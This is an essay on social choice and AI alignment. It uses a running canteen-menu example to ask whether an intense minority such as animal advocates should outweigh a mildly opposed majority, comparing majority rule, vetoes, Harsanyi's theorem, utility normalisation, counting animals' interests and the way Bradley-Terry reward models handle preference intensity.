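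Defenders of majority rule have noticed this weak point. Kendall and Carey quote the political theorist Henry Mayo, who conceded that it would offend common sense for a lukewarm 51% to overrule a passionate 49%. He thought the case artificial, except possibly for "alienated or permanent" minorities. Whether animal advocates are a permanent minority depends on the issue. They can win on how farms treat animals, as California's votes on hen cages showed, but they probably lose repeatedly on what everyone eats. One shared AI model could make this worse, because training can settle what everyone eats once, and the model can then repeat that answer in every conversation.

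### Should a language model return what the majority prefers?

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a majority ranks one response first, the language model should return that response. It calls this property majority consistency and shows that ordinary RLHF lacks it.

In the example, five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green last. A majority therefore prefers blue to each of the other colours. But standard RLHF effectively uses the Borda rule, which scores each option by how many comparisons it wins. Red wins seven, blue six and green two, so the trained model favours red. If green had not been an option, blue would have won. The proposed remedy is a maximal lottery, a rule that always picks the option that beats every other one head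 to head, if there is one, and may choose at random when majority preferences form a cycle.

This disagreement makes no difference for the two menus. With only two options, RLHF already favours the majority's choice, and a maximal lottery would select B every time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues' proposal would matter when the assistant had many possible menus to choose from. In that case a minority's favourite sometimes wins by accident, and the proposal would prevent this.

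They find it counterintuitive that red wins, but nobody ranks red last, and two people in five rank blue last. If everyone's utilities are evenly spaced, with the same gap between first and second choice as between second and third, red also has the higher total utility. So whether the example shows a fault in RLHF depends on whether you already think only the order of people's preferences should count.

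Other work on alignment tends to assume majority consistency instead of arguing for it. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) describes it as a natural requirement that a model output the response that beats all others in pairwise comparisons. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) points out that a reward model can score one response above another even when most people prefer the other, and it uses the words "needless to say" to introduce the claim that a final ranking should agree with the majority. Political theorists have long argued about the intensity problem, so that claim probably needs defending. The strongest support for it is still the case for counting heads, which is weaker when the same people keep losing.

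### How intense minorities get their way

In practice, majorities often yield to minorities. In *Polyarchy & Participation*, Krouse (1982) describes how Dahl came to see real democracies as systems of "minorities rule", in which organised minorities bargain with one another while most people pay little attention. On this view, elections matter because they increase the number of minorities whose preferences leaders have to consider.

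Hill explains why a politician who wants only votes might side with a minority. His model has two candidates and three voters, two of whom want one policy while the third wants the opposite. Each voter's choice depends on the policies and on a random shock representing everything else that sways people. Hill draws the shock evenly from a wide range, so a voter who cares twice as much about a policy is twice as responsive to it. A candidate therefore gains votes by siding with the lone voter whenever that voter cares more than the other two combined. Competition for votes leads candidates to the same policy that adding up utilities would, even though nobody does so on purpose. By this reasoning, a candidate for canteen manager should promise the animal-friendly menu, since 80 is more than 45.

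This depends on how people's votes respond to what they care about. Hill writes that other distributions of the shock would leave the incentives unchanged, but they can change the result in the running case. Suppose people chose between candidates in the way they choose between menus in the Bradley-Terry model. If both candidates promised B, each would expect 50 votes. A candidate who switched to A would lose eleven votes from everyone else and gain five from the ten advocates, who would go from an even chance of voting for that candidate to near certainty. The advocates could not add more than five votes however much they cared, because the candidate already expected five of their ten.

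In Hill's model, candidates know what people want but not how much they want it, and voters have a reason to exaggerate. So people who care intensely show it by doing something that takes money, time or effort, such as donating, attending rallies or writing letters. In one version of the equilibrium, only the intense minority acts. In another, intense people on both sides act, and each can do so with less effort. Hill finds that letting people send these signals can raise total welfare, because the minority's occasional wins can be worth more than the majority's losses. The majority is still worse off when policy goes against it.

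Hill developed the argument in a book, *Frustrated Majorities*. The chapter *Theory and Model Results* (2022) stresses that candidates also sometimes side with the majority against an intense minority. In his *Response to Kirby Goidel, Nicholas T. Davis, and Keith Gaddie’s Review* (2023), Hill says this happens when the minority is too small or not intense enough, and that he doesn't necessarily think frustrated majorities are a good thing. His welfare calculation leaves out harm to bystanders, such as from a violent protest.

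The review he was answering, *Frustrated Majorities* (Goidel, Davis and Gåddie, 2023), gives gun control and abortion as issues on which popular majorities in America lose to committed minorities. The reviewers doubt that candidates know what the majority wants, since politicians often misjudge public opinion and may infer it from the same letters and donations that are supposed to reveal intensity. They also ask what to conclude about people who lack the means to send a signal. That seems to me the more serious objection to any system that measures caring by effort or money, because a $500 donation might show deep concern or just a large bank balance.

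Voting can itself signal how strongly people care, because it takes some trouble. Suppose people vote only if the trouble is less than the expected benefit, which is their utility gap multiplied by the chance that one vote decides the result. An advocate's gap is 16 times a non-advocate's, so she will put up with 16 times as much trouble. If the trouble varies uniformly from zero upwards, with the same distribution in both groups, advocates turn out at about 16 times the rate of everyone else. When 80% of them vote, only 5% of the ninety others do, and A wins by 8 votes to about 4.5, the same ratio as the utilities (80 to 45).

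The idea that turnout can let a minority win a large election goes back at least to Campbell's *Large Electorates and Decisive Minorities* (1999). *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012) shows that when voting is costly and voluntary, turnout adjusts so that majority rule picks the option with the higher total utility in large elections, and that no supermajority rule does the same. This result assumes that people vote because they might decide the outcome. In a large electorate that chance is tiny, yet millions of people vote, so most of them must have another reason.

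Paid raters who must choose a response from every pair resemble compulsory voters, so all ninety mild preferences count. A thumbs-up button that users can ignore is more like voluntary voting, so the feedback might come mostly from people who care, though this is only a conjecture. Krishna and Morgan's voters weigh the effort of voting against the chance of changing the result, and someone clicking a thumb probably doesn't. Whether someone clicks might depend as much on boredom or annoyance as on how much the answer matters to them.

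### Voters who consider other people's stakes

*Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) begins with 100 voters who split evenly between two options. Supporters of the first option each get 1 unit of benefit from it, while supporters of the second each get 100 units from theirs. A voting rule that uses only rankings may pick the first option, even though the second provides a hundred times as much total benefit. A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio between the total benefit of the best option and that of the option it picks. This ratio has no upper limit when voters consider only their own benefit. However, even a ballot that records only A or B can reflect intensity if voters consider one another's interests before they fill it in.

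Flanigan and colleagues then suppose that voters are public-spirited. Each voter values an option at (1 − γ) times their own utility plus γ times everyone's average utility, where γ ranges from 0, for a purely self-interested voter, to 1, for a voter who cares only about the average.

In the running case, one of the ninety personally prefers B by 0.5 units, but A is better on average by 0.35 (the 35 units divided among a hundred people). She switches to A when 0.35γ is greater than 0.5(1 − γ), or when γ is above about 0.59. This is a demanding threshold, because she has to give the group more weight than herself. But the strength of the advocates' preference now affects the result. If they preferred A by 80 units instead of 8, the average difference would be 7.55, and she would switch at a γ of just over 0.06.

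The better option's total utility is at most 1 + ((1 − γ)/γ) × (n/w) times the winner's, where n is the number of voters, w is the number who rank the winner above the better option, and γ is the public spirit of the least public-spirited voter. This limit exists because a public-spirited person who still votes for the worse option must personally benefit a lot from it, and the more people who do so, the higher that option's total utility must be. In a simple majority vote between two options, the better option's total utility is therefore at most 19 times the winner's if everyone has a γ of at least 0.1, and at most 3 times if everyone has a γ of at least 0.5.

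With many options, the bound also depends on the voting rule. It stays constant for Copeland's rule, which picks the option that wins the most head-to-head majority contests, but grows with the number of options for plurality voting and the Borda rule. Flanigan and colleagues also show that their bounds still hold with some selfish voters and some mistakes about other people's utilities.

The ninety would need some way to learn how much the menu matters to the advocates. Flanigan and colleagues suggest deliberation, and cite evidence that it makes people more public-spirited. Kendall and Carey would have been sceptical, because they thought that ordinary voters struggle to express even their own preferences in an election, and that asking them to anticipate how others will react overburdens them. An office of a hundred people could at least discuss the menu, but raters who compare responses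 alone would have to guess how strongly advocates feel.

### A veto in proportion to numbers

A minority could also have the power to block the options it likes least. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) explains that the economist Hervé Moulin let each group veto a number of options proportional to its size. The options that no group can block form the proportional veto core, which Moulin proved always contains at least one option.

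In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose letting subgroups of voters block options when an AI system writes a statement on behalf of a divided group. They criticise the Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts such statements, for choosing between drafts with a voting rule that readily overrides a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. Under their definition, a subgroup blocks an option if the share of other options that all its members prefer to it is greater than one minus the subgroup's share of the voters.

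The ten advocates are a tenth of the voters, so they can block B only if they all prefer more than 90% of the options to it. They prefer only A, which is 50% of the options, so they cannot block B. The other ninety voters can block A if they all prefer more than 10% of the options to it. They prefer B, which is 50% of the options, so they block A. With two options, the proportional veto core gives the same result as majority rule.

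The advocates can block an option only if there are at least 11 to choose from, and an AI system can easily write that many. Suppose it writes 100 menus, and the advocates rank them in exactly the opposite order from the majority. The advocates can block the nine menus they like least, which are the majority's nine favourites. The 90 people in the majority can block the 89 they like least. The two menus left are the majority's tenth and eleventh choices. The veto therefore moves the result about a tenth of the way towards the advocates, in line with their share of the group, and it would move it just as far if they barely cared.

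The result also depends on who writes the list. If 95 of the 100 menus are near-copies of the usual one, blocking nine of them achieves little. Chooi and colleagues accept that the mix of options must be broadly acceptable to the voters, and suggest that a language model's output might often be neutral enough. That is doubtful for menus, given evidence that models share common biases about farmed animals.

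In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) also consider whether each person finds an option acceptable, which rankings don't show. They ask which options society should consent to, leaving the final choice for later, and in their version of the veto nobody can help block an option they accept. This could matter a great deal when the majority's preference is mild. Someone who prefers the usual menu by half a unit may well find the other menu, A, perfectly acceptable, much as the raters in *Hidden Consensus* often accepted several responses. If all ninety do, they can no longer block A.

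Dong et al. also hold that an option some people reject should not get consent when everyone accepts another. If the advocates find B unacceptable and everyone accepts A, this principle excludes B, and the animal-friendly menu wins without anyone measuring a utility gap. But the principle no longer excludes B if even one colleague can't accept the bean stew, because it requires everyone to accept A.

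## Should a stronger preference count for more?

Vetoes and questions about what people can accept may help the advocates, but they don't measure how much more the advocates care. Adding up the utility gaps takes that difference into account directly. Response A then wins by 80 units to 45, and would keep winning until the gap for each person in the majority reached about 0.89.

A wins because each advocate cares 16 times as much as a colleague, while colleagues outnumber advocates only nine to one. Gaps of 800 and 50 would give the same winner, so we need to know only how an advocate's units compare with a colleague's, not how much people care in absolute terms. A wins as long as one of an advocate's units is worth more than 0.5625 of a colleague's (45 divided by 80).

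As early as 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60%. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) quotes this while discussing three people whose majority votes form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If one of them strongly prefers C to B and the other two only slightly prefer B to C, then C might be the best choice. Baum adds that somebody then has to measure the strength of these preferences and compare it between people.

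### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that anyone who reasons consistently about risk, and who favours whatever is better for everyone, must accept some version of adding up people's utilities. He started from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. In this theory, a person's preferences can be represented by giving each outcome a number, called its utility, and she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. You calculate a gamble's expected utility by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the results.

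These numbers capture intensity because they reflect the risks a person would take. Suppose a third menu is a compromise between A and B. If an advocate finds it exactly as good as a coin toss between A and B, it sits halfway between them on her scale. If she finds it as good as a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B, it is nearly as good as A.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give the theorem three premises:

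- Each person's ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory.
- The moral ranking of gambles, from worse to better overall, obeys it too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The moral ranking therefore matches a weighted sum of people's utilities. In symbols, W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b, where each U is one person's utility, each a is that person's weight, and b is a constant that doesn't affect comparisons between options. d’Aspremont and Mongin (2018), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, describe W as the utility function of a moral observer.

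In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof, Ann would like an apple, Bob would like a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. In one coin toss, heads gives each of them the fruit they want and tails gives them both coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Each person has a 50% chance of the fruit they want in either toss, so the two tosses are equally good for each of them. By the third premise, the tosses are therefore equally good overall. If the outcome where both get coconuts has a value of zero, then half the value of pleasing both people equals half the value of pleasing Ann alone plus half the value of pleasing Bob alone. Doubling both sides shows that the value of pleasing both is the sum of the values of pleasing each.

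Everybody at the canteen gets the same menu, so the menu can't be changed for one person alone. The proof therefore depends on imaginary cases in which people's outcomes vary separately. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this is harmless, since ethics can consider situations that are merely possible.

Some people reject the theorem's philosophical assumptions, which Harsanyi called "almost trivial" (quoted in Mongin 1994). An egalitarian might prefer the toss that treats Ann and Bob alike, because the other one always leaves somebody with a coconut while somebody else enjoys their fruit. She would have to deny that two gambles are equally good overall whenever they are equally good for each person. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that giving people a fair chance can also matter in itself. Adding up preferences leaves this out. The office loses 35 units each time it serves B, so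 maximising the sum means serving A every week, even though many people would think it fairer to alternate.

Some advocates' preferences may not fit expected utility theory. Baum points out that people often hold "protected" values, which they refuse to trade against anything else. An advocate who wouldn't accept even a one-in-a-billion chance of caging a hen, whatever she got in return, violates one of the theory's axioms, and no finite number describes how much she cares. If we call her gap infinite, she outweighs the ninety by herself. If one colleague has an equally absolute preference for omelettes, the sum is undefined. Capping everyone's gap would solve this, but Baum notes that a cap misrepresents the people it applies to.

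### What the theorem leaves open

Someone who accepts all three premises still has to choose the weights. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* explains that the original theorem lets some people's utilities count for more than others'. If everyone has a weight of 1, A wins by 80 to 45. If each advocate has a weight of one half, B wins by 45 to 40, and this result satisfies the theorem just as well.

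Giving everyone's utilities equal weight requires a common unit, but the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary. We could double all of an advocate's utilities without changing any of her preferences, including her preferences between gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive an unweighted sum by adding a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. But that principle makes sense only if we can say when two people have the same level of well-being.

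Even then, total utility may not equal total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected that utilities derived from gambles needn't increase in proportion to a person's well-being. Suppose that utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with none have a total of only about 3.2. Maximising total utility therefore gives priority to people who are worse off, unlike maximising total well-being. So whether the people who gain most should get the menu they prefer might also depend on how well off they are otherwise.

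Applying Harsanyi's theorem to the running case also requires assuming that two ways of measuring intensity agree. Harsanyi's utilities come from the risks people would take, whereas the 8 and the 0.5 come from how consistently they choose one response over the other. On the second measure, a careful reader who almost never picks the wrong menu would seem to care more than a careless one who minds just as much.

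### Can anyone compare two people's preferences?

In the 1930s, the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that science couldn't compare different people's satisfaction. Nobody can observe how satisfied another person is, he said, so any claim that one person gains more than another rests on a convention or a value judgment. He told of an Indian official who explained utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that it couldn't be right because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he couldn't think of an experiment that would prove him wrong. The same problem arises when an animal advocate says she cares 16 times as much as her colleagues.

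Other economists went further. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) reports that Paul Samuelson believed welfare economics gained nothing from going beyond ordinal information. He still seemed to hold this view when he wrote a eulogy for Dennis Robertson, an economist who had defended cardinal utility. He praised Robertson as a man who could almost make you believe in such things.

Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends such comparisons as common sense and points out that questions about equality and distribution can't be answered without them. This seems right for extreme cases. If one colleague has a nut allergy and another slightly prefers walnuts in the salad, we can tell who has more at stake without a theory. But in the canteen case, we need to know whether the advocates care at least nine times as much, not just that they care more.

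Ng draws on an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, who proposed measuring happiness in the smallest steps a person can notice, with each step counting the same for everyone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that a more sensitive person then gains more from the same improvement. That could favour advocates who are sensitive to what is on the menu, but it would equally favour gourmets who are sensitive to how an omelette tastes. The method also measures a person's own pleasure, while most of what an advocate wants concerns what happens to hens.

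Health economists sometimes use a person trade-off, which asks how many people with a small benefit would balance one person with a large one. You could ask the office how many slightly disappointed colleagues would balance one upset advocate. If people said sixteen, that would match the running case. But that match wouldn't help justify the sum, because the method already assumes that benefits to different people add up.

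Harsanyi answered the sceptics differently, arguing that a rational and impartial person must act as if he compared people's utilities, even when he lacks the facts to do so objectively. The canteen manager has to pick a menu. If she accepts the theorem's premises and picks B, she is treating an advocate's unit as worth less than 0.5625 of a colleague's, even if she has never thought about it. This doesn't establish which weight is correct, but it does mean she can't stay neutral by refusing to compare people.

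### Why not use money?

Money seems like a solution because everyone uses the same dollars. Suppose people with equal incomes would pay a dollar per unit to get the menu they prefer. The advocates would offer $80 in total and the other ninety $45, so A would win again. The advocates could also pay each colleague 60 cents to switch to A. They would spend $54 for something worth $80 to them, and everyone would be better off than under B.

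But a dollar matters less to a rich person. Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to somebody with twice the income. If the advocates earn half as much as their colleagues, they will offer only $40 for the same 80 units, and B wins even though the menu and everyone's feelings are unchanged. If the advocates were the richer group, they would win with much weaker preferences.

An actual payment at least compensates the people who lose. An AI developer who only estimated what each group would pay, then trained a model to suit the group that would pay more, would favour the rich without compensating anyone. The estimates would also leave out hens' own preferences, because hens can't pay.

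### Giving everyone a scale of the same length

If utilities have no natural common unit, we could rescale them so that everyone has the same total influence. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) study a family of such methods, which they call statistical normalisation. They start from the problem that, because the units are arbitrary, we can't tell from utility functions alone whether Alice's preference between coffee and tea is twice as strong as Bob's between beer and vodka.

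The simplest method sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1, which *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* calls max-min normalisation. The economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens showed in 1999 that weakened versions of Arrow's conditions lead to this rule, which they named relative utilitarianism. Like majority rule, it is meant to give people equal standing, but it also takes into account that they care about some things more than others.

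If we normalise each person's scores over the two menus alone, each person's preferred menu scores 1 and the other scores 0, so B wins by 90 to 10, just as it would under majority rule. Intensity can make a difference only if the scale also covers other matters, such as pay, parking and holidays, so that a person can care more or less about the menu than about those.

Suppose that everyone's range over all these matters is 10 units. Each advocate's gap of 8 becomes 0.8 of her range, and each colleague's gap of 0.5 becomes 0.05. The totals are 8 for A and 4.5 for B, so A wins. But animal advocates may well care greatly about other things too. If each advocate's range is 20, her gap becomes 0.4, the total for A falls to 4, and B wins. The advocates care as much about hens as before, but they lose on the menu because they also care about other things, such as climate change.

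Adding a proposal that nobody supports can even change the result. Suppose everyone again starts with a range of 10, and daily foie gras is added to the list of possible outcomes. The ninety don't care about it either way, but for the advocates it is 10 units worse than the worst outcome so far. This increases the advocates' range to 20, which makes the canteen switch from A to B, even though it was never going to serve foie gras.

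In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject the range in favour of variance, which measures how widely a person's utilities spread around their average. They claim that giving everyone the same variance is the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say. This method can pick a different menu than the range method does for the same people.

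Suppose the office faces twenty yes-or-no questions, including the menu, and a person's total utility is the sum of what she gets on each. Each of the ninety gains 0.5 units whenever a question goes her way. Each advocate gains 8 units if the menu goes her way, 0.5 on each of four other questions, and nothing on the rest. Everyone's total utility therefore has a range of 10 units. If we count every combination of answers equally, its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 1.12 for each of the ninety and 4.03 for each advocate.

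| Method | Advocate's gap after rescaling | Colleague's gap after rescaling | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.5 | 80 | 45 | A |
| Range | 0.8 | 0.05 | 8 | 4.5 | A |
| Variance | 1.98 | 0.45 | 19.8 | 40.2 | B |

Normalising by variance is harder on people who concentrate their concern, because one large gap spreads out a person's utilities more than many small ones do. The advocates in this office can't win under it. Each would need to count nine times as much as a colleague, but would count only about 4.5 times as much even if they cared about nothing except the menu. Quadratic voting also normalises preferences, by giving everyone a fixed budget to divide among issues.

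*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, says the project failed in a sense because no method was clearly best. It also says that every method of this kind is vulnerable to lying or to the foie gras problem unless it makes one person a dictator or ignores unanimous preferences.

Normalisation is also better for treating people fairly than for measuring how much they care. If one person feels strongly about everything and another hardly minds what happens, rescaling removes that difference. You might accept this in order to give everyone an equal say. But if you wanted to count intensity because some people have more at stake, normalisation loses some of the information you need.

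### Does a wish about hens belong in the sum?

This assumes that the advocates' 8 units belong in the sum. Dworkin argued that external preferences like these should be excluded because including them counts some people twice. In one of his examples, a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their support, each swimmer benefits from his own preference and his admirers' preferences, while theatregoers have only their own. Counting everybody's external preferences therefore violates the principle that each person counts once.

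*Individual preferences and social justice* quotes Harsanyi as defining social utility in terms of people's personal preferences. He also refused to count preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, because he thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, and goodwill can't require us to help somebody do harm. An advocate's wish to keep hens out of cages isn't malicious, so this exclusion doesn't affect it. But Harsanyi later agreed with Dworkin that external preferences in general should not count, which would remove most of the advocates' 8 units. If it removed all of them, B would win by 45 to 0.

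Dworkin's double-counting argument works for the swimmers because their own preferences are already in the sum. Since no one has counted the hens' interests, an advocate's preference adds something that would otherwise be left out, and nothing is counted twice. This is the best reason to keep external preferences about animals even if we exclude other kinds.

It stops working once somebody counts the hens' interests directly. Suppose A keeps thirty hens out of cages, and this is worth 1 unit to each hen on the same scale used for everyone else. There are four ways to calculate the total.

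| What the sum includes for A | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' concern only | 80 | 45 | A |
| The hens' welfare only | 30 | 45 | B |
| Both | 110 | 45 | A |
| Neither | 0 | 45 | B |

Counting both a hen's suffering and an advocate's objection to it seems to count the same suffering twice. Counting neither leaves the suffering out entirely. A developer could easily make either mistake. It might write a rule about animal welfare into its model's guidelines and also train the model on feedback from advocates, or it might leave animals out of the guidelines and discount the advocates' feedback as an attempt to impose their values.

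Not all of the advocates' concern duplicates the hens' suffering, however. An advocate who loses sleep over caged hens suffers too. Suppose that 2 of her 8 units reflect this distress. Adding the distress of all ten advocates to the hens' welfare gives 50 units, and A wins by 5. In principle this is the right way to count, but nobody knows how to divide an advocate's preference into her own distress and her concern for hens. Asking her probably wouldn't help, since she may not know.

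Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish between moral aggregation, which weighs the values that bear on a decision, and social aggregation, which combines different people's views. (This is Kevin Baum, not the Seth Baum who discusses Yudkowsky.) Using one total for both leads to counting the hens' welfare twice. The distinction suggests a way to avoid this, which is to use the hens' welfare to judge which menu is better and the advocates' preferences to decide whose view prevails.

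### Intense people who want something else

A preference of a given strength adds the same amount to the sum whatever it is about. If ten people in an office insist on meat at every meal and the other ninety mildly prefer something greener, with gaps of 8 and 0.5, the meat-eaters win by the same margin as the animal advocates did. Anyone who supports the advocates because they care more has to support these ten as well.

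Some minorities with intense preferences want to restrict other people. Suppose ten people in an office of 100 object to halal dishes on the menu by 8 units each, and the other ninety prefer to keep them by half a unit each. If nobody needs halal food, the objectors win by 80 to 45. If five of the ninety are Muslims who care by 8 units each, the total for keeping the dishes rises to 82.5 and the objectors lose. With only four Muslims, the total is 75 and the objectors win. The rule therefore gives a religious minority little protection, because the result can depend on whether it has one more member.

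Cases like this were Dworkin's reason for excluding external preferences. The exclusion would rule out the objectors' preference, since they want to control what other people eat, but it would rule out the animal advocates' preference for the same reason. We could try to keep the advocates' preference on the ground that they speak for beings who have no vote. But opponents of abortion make the same claim about fetuses, and some environmentalists make it about rivers and forests. To decide between these claims, we need to know which of these beings have interests and how much is at stake for them, and we can't learn that from how strongly their defenders feel.

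A defender of the sum could argue, with some justification, that strong feeling is at least evidence that something important is at stake. People who have visited egg farms probably know more about them than people who haven't, and a strong preference may reflect what they saw. But people on both sides of a question can feel strongly, as abolitionists and slaveholders both did about slavery.

Baum's example of the chatbot Tay shows how badly a system can go wrong when it gives persistent users more weight. Microsoft designed Tay to learn from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a vocal minority taught it to repeat obscenities. Baum suggests that giving each person an equal say might have worked better. Tay's behavior depended on how often people wrote to it rather than how much they cared, but a developer would struggle to distinguish the two in feedback records.

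Animal advocates feel strong concern for animals but are deeply uncertain how much animals matter. A newsletter post from Anima International, an animal advocacy organisation, describes experts in animal ethics as ranging from divided to clueless about how to weigh the suffering of simpler minds against that of more complex ones. The writer is 98% confident that AI systems should treat animals as sentient, but only 55% confident in their answer to one basic question about how an animal's capacity for welfare varies with its number of neurons. A colleague estimates that a human's capacity for welfare is between 1 and about 100,000 times a chicken's.

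If one hen matters as much as one person, keeping thirty hens out of cages matters about as much as doing the same for thirty people. If it takes 100,000 hens to matter as much as one person, the thirty hens might add almost nothing to the total. The same advocate could prefer A by 8 units in either case, because she can't tell which is true. Her 8 is therefore good evidence of how much she cares, but poor evidence of how much is at stake for the hens.

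### Putting the animals into the sum

Several writers on AI conclude that animals' interests should count directly. Baum divides the design of an AI that aggregates preferences into three choices: whose views count (standing), how to find out those views (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). He argues that developers can't leave these choices to the AI, because how it makes them depends on how they set it up. Women in the United States got the vote when men voted to give it to them, so even a decision to include more people depended on who was already included.

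To illustrate standing, Baum imagines robots that manage livestock. If the robots learn their values only from humans, they could continue the abuses of factory farming, or make them worse by replacing farm workers who feel some sympathy for the animals. If the robots also learn from the animals, they might find ways to treat the animals better without producing less food. When human and animal interests conflict, the robots might produce less food or, in the extreme case, set the animals free.

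Measurement is harder, because researchers have to make sweeping assumptions to interpret an animal's behaviour or brain scans. For beings that nobody can measure in these ways, such as future generations, Baum suggests a proxy who tries to state what the being would want. The advocates already act as proxies for the hens by default, but a proxy should report the hens' stakes rather than her own feelings about them. An honest proxy who believed that the hens gained 30 units from A would report 30, even if she and her friends preferred A by 80.

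Once animals have standing, somebody must decide how much each one counts. Baum points out that one vote per individual makes little sense if bacteria can vote. Giving animals less weight because humans are more cognitively sophisticated would, by the same reasoning, give humans less weight than a sufficiently advanced AI. In the canteen, the weight given to a hen could decide the outcome. If being out of a cage is worth more than 1.5 units to each of the thirty hens, they outweigh the ninety people even without counting the advocates.

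People also have an incentive to fight over who counts. Baum's later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could bias an AI by changing the society whose values it combines, through fertility policy or even genocide.

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret makes the fullest case for including animals directly. He criticises coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would agree it wanted if people knew more and had longer to think. Under it, animals matter only as much as those idealised humans would care about them. Moret would include every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, so the AI would also work out what hens, for example, would want under ideal conditions.

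Moret asks what we would think of an AI that followed only the idealised wishes of men, or of the chief executive whose company built it. Men might decide on reflection to give women's interests equal weight, but most of us would still reject the plan because women would be harmed if they didn't. Moret thinks the risk to animals is greater, since humans tend to care less about beings unlike them and already cause immense suffering on farms for the sake of taste.

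This is a strong argument against relying on human goodwill alone, as the canteen does when the hens' only influence comes through the advocates. Moret's alternative may not be feasible, since he admits that we have no idea what a squirrel would want after idealised reflection. It would be simpler to take into account how well or badly the hens live than to ask what they would prefer after such reflection.

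Yudkowsky has objected that including animals would be unfair to people who don't want them included, because the programmers would be siding with those who care more about animals when they should be impartial between people. Moret replies that the objection assumes only humans have a claim to be represented. According to a common principle in democratic theory, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say, and a superintelligent AI would affect animals. He adds that, not long ago, many people in power would have found it just as natural to leave out large groups of humans.

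The same disagreement appears in online forums on AI alignment and effective altruism. Some people argue that even a well-chosen way of combining human preferences will produce speciesist values, because most humans want to keep using animals as they do now. On this view, an AI that protected animals would be misaligned with what people want. Others reply that no minority should impose its values on everyone else. They say that nearly every group believes the world faces a moral catastrophe unless its own values prevail, and that if vegans insist on including animals, other groups will insist on including God, trees or their ancestors. They defend an equal share for each living human as the simplest arrangement that rivals could agree on. They add that anyone who cares about animals could use her own share to protect them.

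That reply is about how to reach an agreement, and it may be correct, since people negotiating over a powerful AI have to deal with one another but not with animals. But it only explains why animals would lose out and doesn't justify that outcome. Under it, advocates would also have to use their influence to protect someone else's welfare, while their colleagues could use theirs to get the lunch they want. Still, Moret concedes that pushing to include animals against determined opposition could provoke a backlash and leave them worse off than if nobody had tried.

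## What does a Bradley-Terry reward model do with intensity?

Developers who train AI systems on human feedback can't add up people's utilities, because they see only which responses raters pick. Any information a reward model has about how much people care must come from those choices.

The Bradley-Terry model connects the two with one formula. If a person attaches utilities u(A) and u(B) to two responses, the probability that she picks A is

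σ(u(A) − u(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This is the logistic function. When the gap is zero, it equals one half, so she picks at random. As the gap grows, it climbs steadily at first and then flattens as it approaches 1. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, treats the model as a natural starting point for comparisons, much as the bell curve is for measurements. Only the difference between the utilities matters, so we can't tell from the picks whether someone loves both menus or hates both.

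An advocate has a gap of 8, so she picks A with probability σ(8), or 99.97%. A colleague has a gap of 0.5 the other way and picks A with probability σ(−0.5), or 37.8%. If everyone makes the comparison equally often, A's share of the wins is

0.1 × 0.9997 + 0.9 × 0.3775 = 0.440.

The developer then fits a single score gap to all these choices, as if one person had made them. The best fit is the gap r for which σ(r) = 0.440. This gives r = ln(0.440/0.560) = −0.24, so A scores 0.24 below B.

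*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this imaginary person a "mythical user". In the canteen example, the mythical user prefers the usual menu by 0.24 units, while the real users' average preference is for the animal-friendly menu, by 0.35 units.

The developer can't detect the error, because a hundred people who all preferred B by 0.24 units would produce the same 44% for A, and for them B would be the better menu. Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem arises for any curve that isn't a straight line, even with only two responses and unlimited data.

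### Why caring more stops helping

On the flat part of the curve, a larger gap hardly changes how often a person picks the option she prefers. I'll call this saturation. To see how soon it starts, we can vary the advocates' gap and keep their colleagues' gap at 0.5.

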